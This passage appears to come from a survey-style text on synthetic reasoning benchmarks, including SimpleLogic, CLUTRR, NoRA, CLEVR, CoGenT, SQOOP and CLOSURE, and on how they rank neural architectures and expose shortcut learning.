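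This comparison is too limited to show that BossNet has the better design for natural conversation. Ganhotra and colleagues tested one saved model of each type, the best of several runs, and did not report how much the runs varied. Neither BossNet nor GLMP was trained on the added turns. On bAbI+, training on disfluent dialogues almost doubled the accuracy of Hupkes and colleagues' network, so GLMP might recover with similar training. To find out, researchers would have to retrain both networks on dialogues with the added turns.

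## Resampling logic and kinship problems

The restaurant experiments changed the wording of a test. Researchers can also keep the wording and the task the same and change only how the program samples its problems. This should not affect a network that has learned the intended rule.

### Logic puzzles about Alice

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, used this method to test whether BERT can learn simple deduction. Each of their problems, which they call SimpleLogic, has some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a query. This one is cut down from an example with 66 rules:

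- Facts: Alice is lonely. Alice is tender.
- Rules: If lonely, then tame. If tame, then friendly. If friendly, then dull. If tender and plain and lonely, then elegant.
- Query: Alice is dull?

Forward chaining solves any such problem by adding the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all hold, and repeating until nothing new appears. Here the first round adds *tame*, the second *friendly* and the third *dull*, so the answer is true and the problem has a depth of 3. If the query were *elegant*, the answer would be false, because nothing proves *plain* and anything without a proof counts as false.

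A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, and a depth of 0 to 6. The adjectives come from a fixed list of 150, and their everyday meanings are irrelevant.

### Two ways to draw the same problems

If a program drew SimpleLogic problems uniformly at random, over 99.99% would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two other samplers. The rules-first sampler picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and works out the answer by forward chaining. The labels-first sampler first labels each adjective true or false and arranges the adjectives in layers. True adjectives in the bottom layer become facts, and each higher adjective gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same label as it does. The sampler then adds random rules, leaving out any that would prove a false adjective.

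The rules-first sampler covers the whole of SimpleLogic. Zhang and colleagues say that the labels-first sampler does too, but its pseudo-code leaves out some problems, such as those where the only rule for an adjective combines a fact with something derived from that fact. This weakens the test of a network trained on labels-first problems, but not the test of one trained on rules-first problems.

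They drew 560,000 problems from each sampler, split equally among the seven depths, and trained BERT on each set and on a mixture. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
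| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason. The evidence is strongest for the network trained on labels-first problems. Its accuracy is close to chance at depth 2 and then rises with depth, whereas the accuracy of a network that chained rules with occasional mistakes would fall. The network trained on rules-first problems did better. It still scored 96.0% at depth 3 on labels-first problems, so it may have learned something close to forward chaining for short proofs and relied on other cues for long ones.

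### More rules, more true answers

Adding the rule *If lonely, then plain* to the example would make Alice elegant. No extra rule could stop her being dull, because in this kind of logic new rules can add conclusions but never remove them. With the facts fixed, a query is therefore more likely to be true when a problem has more rules. In the rules-first data, the answer is true for half the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80, so a network can beat guessing by counting rules.

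Zhang and colleagues call such regularities statistical features and argue that they are inherent in logic. They found that the number of rules also predicts the answer in labels-first and uniformly drawn problems. Like the multiplications by zero in modular arithmetic, this link isn't a mistake in the generator, but its strength differs between samplers, so a network that relies on it does badly when the sampler changes.

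To check whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rules-first data. For every number of rules up to 80, half the answers were true, while the size of the dataset and the spread of rule counts stayed the same. These are the accuracies at depth 6:

| Training problems | Tested on rules first (%) | Tested on balanced (%) | Tested on labels first (%) |
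|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The network trained on ordinary rules-first data lost seven points on the balanced test. Zhang and colleagues say that only its use of the rule count can explain this drop. Their claim is a little too strong, because balancing also makes long problems with false answers much more common, and these may be harder even for a network that reasons properly. Balanced training raised accuracy on labels-first problems by 11 points but left it 29 points below accuracy on rules-first problems, so most of the failure must have other causes.

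### The cost of removing every feature

Balancing becomes expensive when a feature predicts the answer well. Suppose a share *p* of the problems with some feature are true, where *p* is above one half. To end up with *n* such problems, half of them false, a designer needs *n*/2 false ones. Only a share 1 − *p* of the problems are false, so the designer has to draw *n*/(2(1 − *p*)) problems, which is more than *n* by a factor of

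k = 1 / (2(1 − *p*))

About 91% of rules-first problems with 15 facts are true, so balancing true and false answers among them requires generating about 5.5 problems for each one kept, a ratio called k. If the rules also have a certain average length, 97.5% are true and k is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true and k is about 56. Balancing the rule count alone took 20 hours on a 40-core computer, and extending it from 80 rules to 110 would have taken about 200 hours. Because features can combine in endless ways, Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove them all.

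This is a good argument against drawing problems at random and discarding most of them, but a weaker one against building problems in matched pairs. A generator could take a true problem, break its proof by altering one rule, and keep both versions, which would have the same number of facts and rules of the same lengths. Mohsenvand (2026) used a similar method in *Attention at Absolute Zero* for 2-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether a list of either-or conditions can all hold at once. Half of the test puzzles came in pairs built alike, one solvable and one not.

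Even matched pairs cannot remove everything that predicts the answer, because the correct procedure predicts it perfectly. A designer only needs to make sure that models cannot predict the answer by a much easier method.

### Weights that solve the task

Zhang and colleagues also worked out by hand a set of BERT weights that solves every problem in SimpleLogic. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with places for three conditions and a conclusion, and fills any spare place with a condition that is always true. Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. Through attention, each condition receives a value of 0.8 to 1 if some fact or rule has established it, and 0 to 0.2 if not. The layer adds up the three values to get *s* and computes

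10 × [max(0, *s* − 2.3) − max(0, *s* − 2.4)]

If all three conditions hold, *s* is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If any fails, *s* is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. A BERT with *n* layers can handle *n* − 2 rounds, so the standard 12-layer version can solve problems up to depth 10. When Zhang and colleagues ran it with these weights, it made no mistakes.

BERT's failure after training is therefore no evidence that its architecture cannot carry out the deduction. A score of 95–99% on problems from the training sampler also does not show that training found these weights or anything equivalent. Zhang and colleagues expect their conclusion to extend to other neural networks, but they trained only BERT, so the experiment cannot rank architectures.

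A claim that an architecture cannot do something needs a proof. Mohsenvand proves that a network that keeps a record for every pair of items, and updates each record through a third item, cannot decide whether certain sets of parity equations have a solution, whatever its weights. These equations specify whether sums of variables are odd or even. The network's output was identical for solvable and unsolvable versions.

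The same design did learn another kind of deduction, which was to tell from a list of parents and children whether one person is another's ancestor. In all 23 training runs that succeeded, a finite check of the trained weights proved that the network would be right for families of any size, provided that the language model supplying its input read each sentence correctly. The check also rejected the five runs that had failed. Such a proof is far better evidence that the network learned the rule than good results on another test set would be. However, Mohsenvand built one property of logic into the network by constraining it to add conclusions but never withdraw them, whereas BERT had to learn that property from examples.

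### Encoders against decoders

In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) compared architectures directly on problems modelled on SimpleLogic. Each word can draw on the whole input in an encoder such as BERT, but only on what comes before it in a decoder, the usual design for current language models. BART and Flan-T5 combine an encoder with a decoder. Roy and colleagues trained four models on 40,000 problems up to depth 7 and tested them up to depth 11, once with ordinary words and once with random character strings in their place.

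The table also gives the AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate true queries from false ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Design | Accuracy, words (%) | AUC, words | Accuracy, strings (%) | AUC, strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | encoder | 71 | 0.76 | 61 | 0.60 |
| BART | both | 74 | 0.62 | 55 | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5 | both | 76 | 0.66 | 54 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | decoder | 73 | 0.50 | 53 | 0.60 |

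Roy and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that encoders generalise more robustly. With ordinary words, BERT has the highest AUC but the lowest accuracy. With random strings, it is the most accurate but ties with the decoder on AUC. The figures also show a model that is right 73% of the time despite an AUC of 0.50. That could happen if one answer were much more common than the other, in which case accuracies of 71–76% would mean little.

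Neither test changed the sampler, so a network that counted rules could have kept much of its advantage. The models also differed in size and earlier training. GPT-5, which Roy and colleagues assume is a decoder, scored 100% on both tests without training on the task. So a decoder can evidently solve these problems if it is large enough and reasons in writing.

### Kinship stories

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of short stories about families. A program generates a family, picks a relation to ask about, and works backwards to a chain of facts that implies it. Crowd workers wrote 6,016 passages expressing one to three facts each, and the program joins these to make longer stories. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and phones his brother Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. The question is how Brett and Jim are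 related. Boyd must also be Brett's son, so Jim is Brett's grandson.

Sinha and colleagues give the network the two names instead of a written question, a precaution they credit to Kaushik and Lipton. They kept 20% of the passages and 10% of the longer combinations of relations out of the training data, so the test changes both the wording and the reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues compared networks that read the story with a graph network that received the relations directly, as links between people. On stories with two or three relations, the graph network scored 100%. The best text network, BERT with an LSTM on top, scored 67%, and a relation network scored 49%. They present this as a gap between models that work with text and models that work with structured input. The comparison of architectures is badly confounded, because only the text networks had to extract the relations from the story.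 An earlier version of the benchmark, *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (2018), was fairer in this respect, since its LSTM and its graph network both started from text.

Sinha and colleagues' appendix shows how much the difference in input matters. They replaced the crowd workers' passages with simple sentences like those in bAbI and repeated a set of tests with extra facts in the stories. The table includes MAC, a network that goes over the story several times.

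| Network | Crowd-written passages, average (%) | Simple sentences, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 47 | 83 |
| Relation network | 52 | 83 |
| MAC | 53 | 84 |
| BERT with LSTM | 43 | 60 |
| Graph network, given the graph | 82 | 82 |

The graph network's lead over the first three text networks disappeared. The text networks also became competitive when Sinha and colleagues used the same crowd-written passages in training and testing. In the main text, they attribute the earlier gap to the difficulty of parsing unfamiliar wording, but in the appendix they say that text networks tend to exploit familiar wording to reach the answer. Reusing the passages cannot show whether the networks can reason once they can parse the text, as the first explanation implies, or may get good scores with little reasoning, as the second suggests.

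The graph network's perfect score was also fragile. When test stories included extra facts that created a second route between people in the chain, its accuracy fell from 100% to 24%, while the LSTM with attention rose from 58% to 76%. After training on such stories, the graph network scored 98%.

### One network with both kinds of input

Mohsenvand measured how much of the gap comes from reading by giving the pair network both kinds of input. Given the graphs, the network answered 1,039 of 1,048 test stories correctly. CLUTRR's own rules produce two different answers for the other nine. When a language model with 7 billion parameters extracted the relations from the text, accuracy was about 65%. The reasoning part had the same design in both cases, so this gap of 35 points comes from reading.

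Training mattered just as much. Mohsenvand tried four earlier versions of the training procedure on the graphs, and their scores ranged from 6.7% to 98.8%. The validation stories were no longer than the training stories and did not reveal the problem, so Mohsenvand used the test stories to guide the design, which somewhat inflates the final score. A researcher who had stopped at the worst version could have blamed the architecture for a fault in its training.

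Mohsenvand also found a shortcut in how the model read the stories. Training the relation extractor using only the final answers raised accuracy on the stories from 56.5% to 64.6%, but the share of stated relations it named correctly fell from 88.6% to under 80%. The extractor had begun to use some relation names as codes rather than with their ordinary meanings, and the rule table happened to turn these codes into the right answers.

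### When the benchmark matches the design

Even when every network receives graphs as input, CLUTRR favours certain architectures. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues point out in *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) that every CLUTRR answer comes from combining relations along a single path between two people. Several leading designs have this procedure built in, so their high scores show that they suit CLUTRR but are poor evidence that they can reason about relations in general.

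Das and colleagues built a benchmark called NoRA that also requires facts off the path. In one example, a network can establish that Ann is Todd's maternal aunt only by using facts about Wes, who is not on any path between them. The best networks scored 90% on problems like those in training, but none scored above 11% when the solution needed at least three facts off the path.

Rankings on NoRA also changed from test to test. Das and colleagues tried two ways of feeding data to the edge transformer, an architecture that applies attention to pairs of people. When two people were related in several ways, one version kept a single relation and the other averaged them all. The first version led by 74% to 49% on problems with more steps, but the second led by 79% to 25% on problems that required going back and forth along a path.

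NoRA also has shortcuts. Some of its stories contain ambiguous facts, and Das and colleagues found that networks were solving most of the ambiguous problems by shortcuts. The averaging version scored 79% on back-and-forth problems with ambiguity and 6% on those without it, even though ambiguity should make problems harder.

### Written-out reasoning

Writing out the steps might make a network less sensitive to the choice of sampler, because each step is a small problem, such as applying one rule, that appears under any sampler. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) explains this advantage mathematically. In its example, a model trained only on single-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten and addition can work out 7 × 26 by chaining those operations. *CoT Information* (2025) derives how many worked examples from one distribution a learner needs to do well on another, and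 predicts a large benefit only if the training examples are varied enough. In an experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained on problems of at most four steps, and rewarded only for final answers, also solved longer ones.

Large language models still make many mistakes on CLUTRR when they reason in writing. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) compared this with a pipeline in which the model only extracts the stated relations and a program combines them using a table of rules. They completed the table from CLUTRR's own rules.

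| Relations in the chain | GPT-5.4, written steps (%) | GPT-5.4, rule table (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, written steps (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, rule table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 89.2 | 92.9 | 86.8 | 88.9 |
| 4–5 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| 6–7 | 68.2 | 71.8 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| 8–10 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 56.9 | 66.8 |

The program applies the rules without error, so most of the pipeline's errors must come from extracting the relations or from the stories themselves. On the longest chains, GPT-5.4 gains 10 points when the program combines the relations for it, but about 30 points of error remain. Longer CLUTRR stories are evidently harder to read as well as to reason about, so a fall in accuracy with length is weak evidence of a limit on reasoning. Trained people with unlimited time solved every story they received, but Sinha and colleagues gave them chains of at most six relations.

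Reasoning itself seems to be the obstacle on NoRA. Das and colleagues gave o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, the relations as explicit facts and all the rules. It was almost perfect when every fact was on the path, but it solved none of the seven-step problems when three facts were off the path.

Published CLUTRR scores for language models and specialised networks are also hard to compare. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) removed the brackets that mark people's names and put the question into the story, so the language models had to find the names and the question themselves. Mohsenvand compares the 64.6% scored by Mohsenvand's own network with that study's 57.6–61.9% for GPT-4o and 73.2% for GPT-5, but the network used the brackets, so the language models had a harder version of the task.

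## New combinations in synthetic visual questions

CLUTRR's designers kept some chains of relations out of the training data. Visual benchmarks allow the same kind of test with colours, objects and phrases, and researchers have used them for some of the most direct comparisons between architectures. The best known of these benchmarks, CLEVR, was designed to remove the artefacts that had spoiled earlier visual tests.

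### How CLEVR generates its questions

For *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) generated 100,000 pictures and about a million questions. For each picture, the generator picks three to ten objects at random, each with one of three shapes (cube, sphere or cylinder), two sizes, two materials and eight colours. It keeps an exact list of the objects in the picture and their positions.

Every question is written both in English and as a small program. For *How many red things are there?*, the program selects the red objects and counts them. Running the program on the list of objects in the picture gives the correct answer. The questions come from 90 families, each consisting of one program with blanks and about four English templates. The generator rejects questions that are ambiguous or contain unnecessary steps. It would reject *What colour is the cube to the right of the sphere?*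 if the picture had several such cubes, or only one cube in all.

The generator also uses rejection sampling to stop networks from guessing answers from the wording. It discards questions until the possible answers within each family are about equally common.

### How much guessing remained

The table shows accuracies, in per cent, that Santoro and colleagues collected. The first baseline always gives the most common answer for the type of question. The second is an LSTM that receives only the question. The third adds image features, and the fourth uses attention to focus on parts of the image.

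| Question type | Most common answer | Question only | Question and image | With attention | Relation network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 34.6 | 41.7 | 43.7 | 52.2 | 90.1 | 86.7 |
| Existence | 50.2 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| Comparing numbers | 51.0 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 73.5 | 93.6 | 86.5 |
| Naming an attribute | 36.0 | 36.8 | 49.3 | 85.3 | 97.9 | 95.0 |
| Comparing attributes | 51.3 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
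| Overall | 41.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 | 68.5 | 95.5 | 92.6 |

The sampling worked well for questions about attributes, where the question-only network did no better than always giving the most common answer, but less well elsewhere. In *CLEVR*, Johnson and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions make the answer easier to guess, since a picture is less likely to contain a large red cube than a red cube. Descriptions can also help predict which of two groups is larger, which would explain the 70% accuracy on comparing numbers. Counts were hard to balance because a picture has at most ten objects.

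Balancing the answers does not remove shortcuts that use the picture. If every cube in a picture is brown, a network can name the colour of the cube behind the cylinder without finding the cylinder. For each question about an attribute, Johnson and colleagues identified the steps that affected the answer. Accuracy fell as the number of these steps rose, but it had no clear relation to the question's full length. Networks could also treat "in front of the sphere" as "in the front half of the picture". On questions that this shortcut could not solve, the attention network was markedly worse at naming attributes, and no network beat the question-only LSTM at counting. Hudson and Manning (2018) therefore overstate the case in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* when they describe CLEVR as allowing no shortcuts.

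### Relation networks and the designs that passed them

Santoro and colleagues divided each picture into a grid and had their relation network compare every pair of cells. They called its 95.5% accuracy super-human. The human figure comes from majority votes among three crowd workers on 5,500 questions. The network beat people by 7 points on comparing numbers, 3 on counting and on attributes, and about 1 on the other two question types. Some of this lead may come from better guessing when objects are hard to see, because the lead is largest on number comparisons, where the wording of the question helps most with guessing.

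They also wrote that adding a relation network had raised accuracy from 68.5% to 95.5%. But when they retrained the attention network with better settings, it scored 76.6%, so about 8 points of the 27-point gain came from training. Its accuracy on questions comparing attributes rose from 52% to 75%. The CLEVR team had taken the original near-chance score on these questions as a sign that the network could not attend to two objects at once, which now looks doubtful.

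Several designs soon did better. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) built a modular network, which has a small trainable module for each function in CLEVR's programs. One part translates the question into a program, which sets the order in which the modules are connected. The network scored 96.9%. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) used the question to scale and shift the features of an ordinary convolutional network, and reached 97.7%. Hudson and Manning's MAC network, which attends to a few words and part of the picture at each step, reached 98.9%. A modular network in *Transparency by Design* (2018) scored 99.1%. NS-VQA, which turns the picture into a list of objects and runs a program on it with ordinary code, reported 99.8%.

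An experiment in *FiLM* makes it harder to credit the relation network's score to its pairwise comparisons. Perez and colleagues removed from their network every operation that passed information between positions in the image, except the pooling step near the end, and it still scored 95.3%. A network can therefore score about 95% on CLEVR without a dedicated part for comparing objects. This does not show that CLEVR needs no spatial reasoning, because the image features came from a large pretrained network and probably already described each object's surroundings.

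### Swapping the colours

CLEVR has its own test of new combinations, called CoGenT. In the training pictures, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. In the test pictures, the two sets of colours are swapped. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both training and test pictures.

The designers deliberately built an artefact into the training data, where colour alone is enough to tell a cube from a cylinder. When the colours changed, the original attention network's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, while its accuracy on spheres hardly moved. *Transparency by Design* traces the problem in its own network to shape recognition. The network recognised colours on any object, but recognised shapes only in the colours they had in training.

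| Network | Familiar colours (%) | Swapped colours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention network, with extra layers | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| Modular network of Johnson and colleagues | 96.6 | 73.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| *Transparency by Design* | 98.8 | 75.4 |

The ranking barely changed, but the newer networks lost most of their lead over the attention network. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) reports another design that scored below FiLM on familiar colours (97.4%) but well above it on swapped ones (83.5%). *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, describes large drops on CoGenT as common among networks that had nearly solved CLEVR.

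FiLM seems to have learned more than its score on swapped colours suggests. Perez and colleagues took the network's internal settings for a question about cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. The resulting settings let the network count cyan cubes, which it had never seen. The method applied to a third of the test questions and raised accuracy on them from 71.5% to 80.7%.

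A little more training, on 30,000 questions with swapped colours, also helped a great deal. The network from *Transparency by Design* then scored over 96% on both sets, while the modular network of Johnson and colleagues reached 92.7% on the new colours but fell to 76.1% on the old ones. The low scores in the table therefore mainly reflect what the networks learned from the restricted training data rather than what these architectures can learn.

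Longer questions did reverse the ranking of two networks. In the 2017 study, Johnson and colleagues trained their modular network and the attention network only on questions with short programs. The modular network scored 95.9% on short questions, against 74.2% for the attention network, but only 55.3% on long ones, against 64.3%. It had learned to write programs that were too short.

### Letters and digits in new pairs

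*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler test called SQOOP. Each picture has five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 symbols and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

The researchers varied how many partners each symbol had in training. With one partner, *A* might appear only in questions about *A* and *B*, so training covers 144 of the 5,040 questions, or about 3%. The network can then ignore the second symbol in the question, because the first one determines it. The test uses all the remaining pairs. Every training set had a million pictures, so having fewer partners did not mean having less data. To prevent simpler shortcuts, both symbols are always in the picture, and when the answer is no, other symbols stand in the relation asked about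 to each of them.

MAC and FiLM had error rates below 1% when training covered every pair. When training paired each item with only one other, MAC's error rate was 13.7% and FiLM's was 34.7%, against 50% for guessing. The relation network failed to train even with all pairs, so its failure is not evidence of how it handles new combinations.

A modular network with a suitable layout was almost perfect even when training paired each symbol with only one partner. One module received the first symbol, another received the second, and both passed their results to a third module that received the relation. Bahdanau and colleagues call this layout a tree. Modularity alone was not enough. When they connected the same modules in a chain, the network did little better than guessing, although it learned the task easily when training included all pairs.

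They then made the network learn parts of this design. Some versions learned whether to use a tree or a chain, starting from different probabilities of a tree. Another was given the tree but had to learn which words each module should take as input.

| Network | Error with 1 partner (%) | Error with 18 partners (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 13.7 | 0.5 |
| Learned layout, starting at 10% tree | 31.9 | 4.0 |
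| Learned layout, starting at 50% tree | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Learned layout, starting at 90% tree | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tree, learned choice of words | 27.2 | 0.2 |

The layout figures are for one of two types of module, but the other type showed the same pattern. With one partner, the modular network did worse than MAC on average if it had to learn which words to read, or if it was initialised with a bias towards the chain layout. With two partners, the tree-layout network that learned which words to read succeeded in nine runs out of ten, while MAC succeeded in one.

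MAC's result also depends on its size and on chance. Three of 15 runs had errors of about 0.5%, and doubling the width of its vectors cut the average error to 4.6%. Bahdanau and colleagues say that such changes did not significantly reduce the gap. That may be statistically correct, given only five runs and a large spread, but a difference this large should have been tested with more runs.

### Familiar phrases in new places

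In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) kept CLEVR's pictures and recombined its phrases. CLEVR has questions that use the phrase "the same size as" and questions that compare two objects, but none that use the phrase in a comparison. One CLOSURE question is whether another rubber object the same size as the grey cylinder has the same colour as the small shiny block. Seven tests use such phrases in comparisons, inside longer descriptions, and with *and* or *or*.

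The researchers trained every network on CLEVR. They tested the 2017 type of modular network and a new one in which each module passes on a single vector instead of a grid of features. They also ran both with the correct program supplied at test time. The table shows their average results for each group of tests.

| Network | CLEVR (%) | Comparisons, 2 tests (%) | *And* and *or*, 3 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
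| FiLM | 97.0 | 66.0 | 37.0 |
| MAC | 98.5 | 65.8 | 69.8 |
| NS-VQA | 100.0 | 95.8 | 51.1 |
| Modular, grid | 97.9 | 89.5 | 32.4 |
| Modular, vector | 98.0 | 94.9 | 48.3 |
| Modular, grid, correct program | 97.9 | 91.0 | 52.5 |
| Modular, vector, correct program | 98.0 | 98.5 | 88.8 |

All of these networks score within three points of each other on CLEVR, but their ranking on CLOSURE depends on the kind of combination. NS-VQA beat MAC by 30 points on comparisons and lost to it by 19 on *and* and *or*. The 19-point gap is less certain because results varied widely between runs. On one *or* test, the version of MAC in the table scored 75.2%, but the original code scored 57.8%, below NS-VQA's 69.5%.

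The cleanest comparison is between the last two rows. Both networks had the same programs and training data and scored practically the same on CLEVR, but the vector version was 36 points better on *and* and *or*. In further tests, neither giving every module the picture nor sharing weights between modules was enough to produce this gain. It seems to come from reducing each module's output to a vector. This is good evidence for a real difference in design that did not show up in the in-distribution test, although the same team designed both the new module and the benchmark.

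The grid version's failure also qualifies the SQOOP result, since a similar network with the right layout had been perfect on SQOOP. Bahdanau and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. A likely reason is that SQOOP puts new words into one fixed layout, so each module always has the same neighbours, whereas CLOSURE connects modules in arrangements that did not occur in training.

### Architecture or extra supervision

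A modular network's layout has to be supplied. In SQOOP, every question has the same layout, which the researchers chose before training. Fixed connections are an ordinary part of an architecture, like the small filters of a convolutional network. But the researchers knew exactly how the questions were built when they chose these connections, and they also specified which word each module reads. The result shows that a network wired to match the task generalises to new pairs, but it is weak evidence that modular networks would beat MAC on a task whose structure nobody knew in advance.

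Bahdanau and colleagues gave MAC some of the same help by making half its steps attend to the first symbol and half to the second. This version did worse than MAC's successful runs, so specifying which symbols to attend to was not enough, and the wiring probably also matters by itself.

On CLEVR, the layout differs from question to question, and the modular networks learned to produce it from programs supplied with the training questions. These programs add a lot of supervision, since choosing one of CLEVR's roughly 450,000 distinct programs takes almost 19 bits of information, while choosing one of its 28 answers takes under 5. The relation network, FiLM and MAC were trained only on answers. Santoro and colleagues said they could not directly compare their network with one trained on programs, and *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) makes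 the same point about modular networks with an ideal layout.

The number of programs even changes which network scores higher. The modular network of Johnson and colleagues scored 96.9% with all 700,000 programs, 95.4% with 18,000 and 88.6% with 9,000. The relation network scored 95.5%, so the same modular architecture ranked above it, about level with it or below it, depending on the number of programs.

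CLOSURE directly measures how much this supervision helps. The researchers trained networks on CLEVR, then gave them 36 new examples from each of the seven tests. On questions with *and*, NS-VQA reached 100% when the examples came with programs and 51% when it had to infer the programs from the answers. MAC, which uses no programs, reached 93%.

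## Whether benchmarks rank architectures alike

The networks that scored within three points of each other on CLEVR were far apart on CLOSURE, and their order depended on the kind of question. Researchers can also compare whole benchmarks, to see whether an architecture that wins on a synthetic test also wins on questions that people wrote. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for 20 question-answering approaches and 32 benchmarks.

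### Measuring agreement

Liu and colleagues define concurrence as the correlation between two benchmarks' scores for the same set of modelling approaches, where an approach is an architecture together with its training procedure. They train and test each approach on one benchmark, then retrain it from scratch and test it on the other. Concurrence therefore measures whether approaches that do well on one dataset also do well on another, not whether a trained network can handle unfamiliar questions.

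They use two correlations. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's τ uses only the order of the scores. With *n* approaches there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and if the benchmarks put the same approach ahead in *C* pairs and different ones in *D* pairs, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Here is an invented example with four models:

| Model | First benchmark (%) | Second benchmark (%) |
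|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 |
| B | 75 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 85 |
| D | 60 | 50 |

The benchmarks differ only in the order of B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Pearson's r is 0.83 here, and it is often higher than τ. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) reports that r was about 0.2 higher across pairs of language-model benchmarks.

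As a rough guideline, Liu and colleagues call τ above 0.8 high. With 20 approaches and no ties, that means more than 171 of the 190 pairs of approaches are in the same order on both benchmarks.

### Twenty approaches on human-written questions

The 20 approaches date from 2016 to 2020. Ten are networks without pretraining, such as BiDAF and QANet, and ten are pretrained transformers, such as BERT. Liu and colleagues ran each approach six times on each of the 32 benchmarks, once with the training settings used for SQuAD and five times with random alternatives, for a total of 3,840 runs. They measured exact match, the share of questions for which the network gives exactly the expected answer.

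Among the six benchmarks with questions written by people, τ ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 and was at least 0.8 for 12 of the 15 pairs. That is a lot of agreement for such different tests. DROP requires arithmetic, HotpotQA requires combining facts, and NaturalQuestions consists of real search queries. Liu and colleagues conclude that the improvements hold broadly, even though researchers developed them on a few benchmarks.

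This conclusion is safer for pretraining than for architecture. On SQuAD, every pretrained approach beats every approach without pretraining, and these comparisons make up 100 of the 190 pairs. A benchmark that got those 100 right and ordered the rest at random would have an average τ of 0.53. The published scores make it possible to calculate τ separately for each group:

| Benchmark compared with SQuAD | τ, ten without pretraining | τ, ten pretrained | τ, all 20 |
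|---|---|---|---|
| QAMR | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| DROP | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The pretrained approaches are BERT and its close relatives, which differ mainly in size and pretraining. The networks without pretraining differ much more in design, although three of the seven designs appear twice, with and without extra grammatical features. The column for these networks is therefore the best evidence on whether benchmarks rank architectures alike, and none of its values reaches 0.8. The value for NaturalQuestions is low partly because all ten networks scored within 3.4 points of each other there, which left little difference to rank.

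Fill-in-the-blank benchmarks, which a program makes by deleting words from ordinary text, mostly agreed with SQuAD too, with τ between 0.79 and 0.88. The two lowest values, for CNN and ReCoRD, have causes largely unrelated to reading ability. On CNN, the network DocumentReader did unexpectedly badly. Its preprocessing, designed for SQuAD, turned all of CNN's anonymised names into the same unknown-word symbol, so the network could not tell the possible answers apart. Liu and colleagues fixed this, but DocumentReader still came last. ReCoRD's makers had removed every question that a strong network without pretraining answered correctly. The best such network in the study scored 39%, while the worst pretrained one scored 57%.

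### Why bAbI disagrees with SQuAD

Liu and colleagues tested the 11 bAbI tasks whose answers are words in the story, with 900 training and 100 test questions per task. Concurrence with SQuAD was low, which they attribute to scores often being near perfect or near chance.

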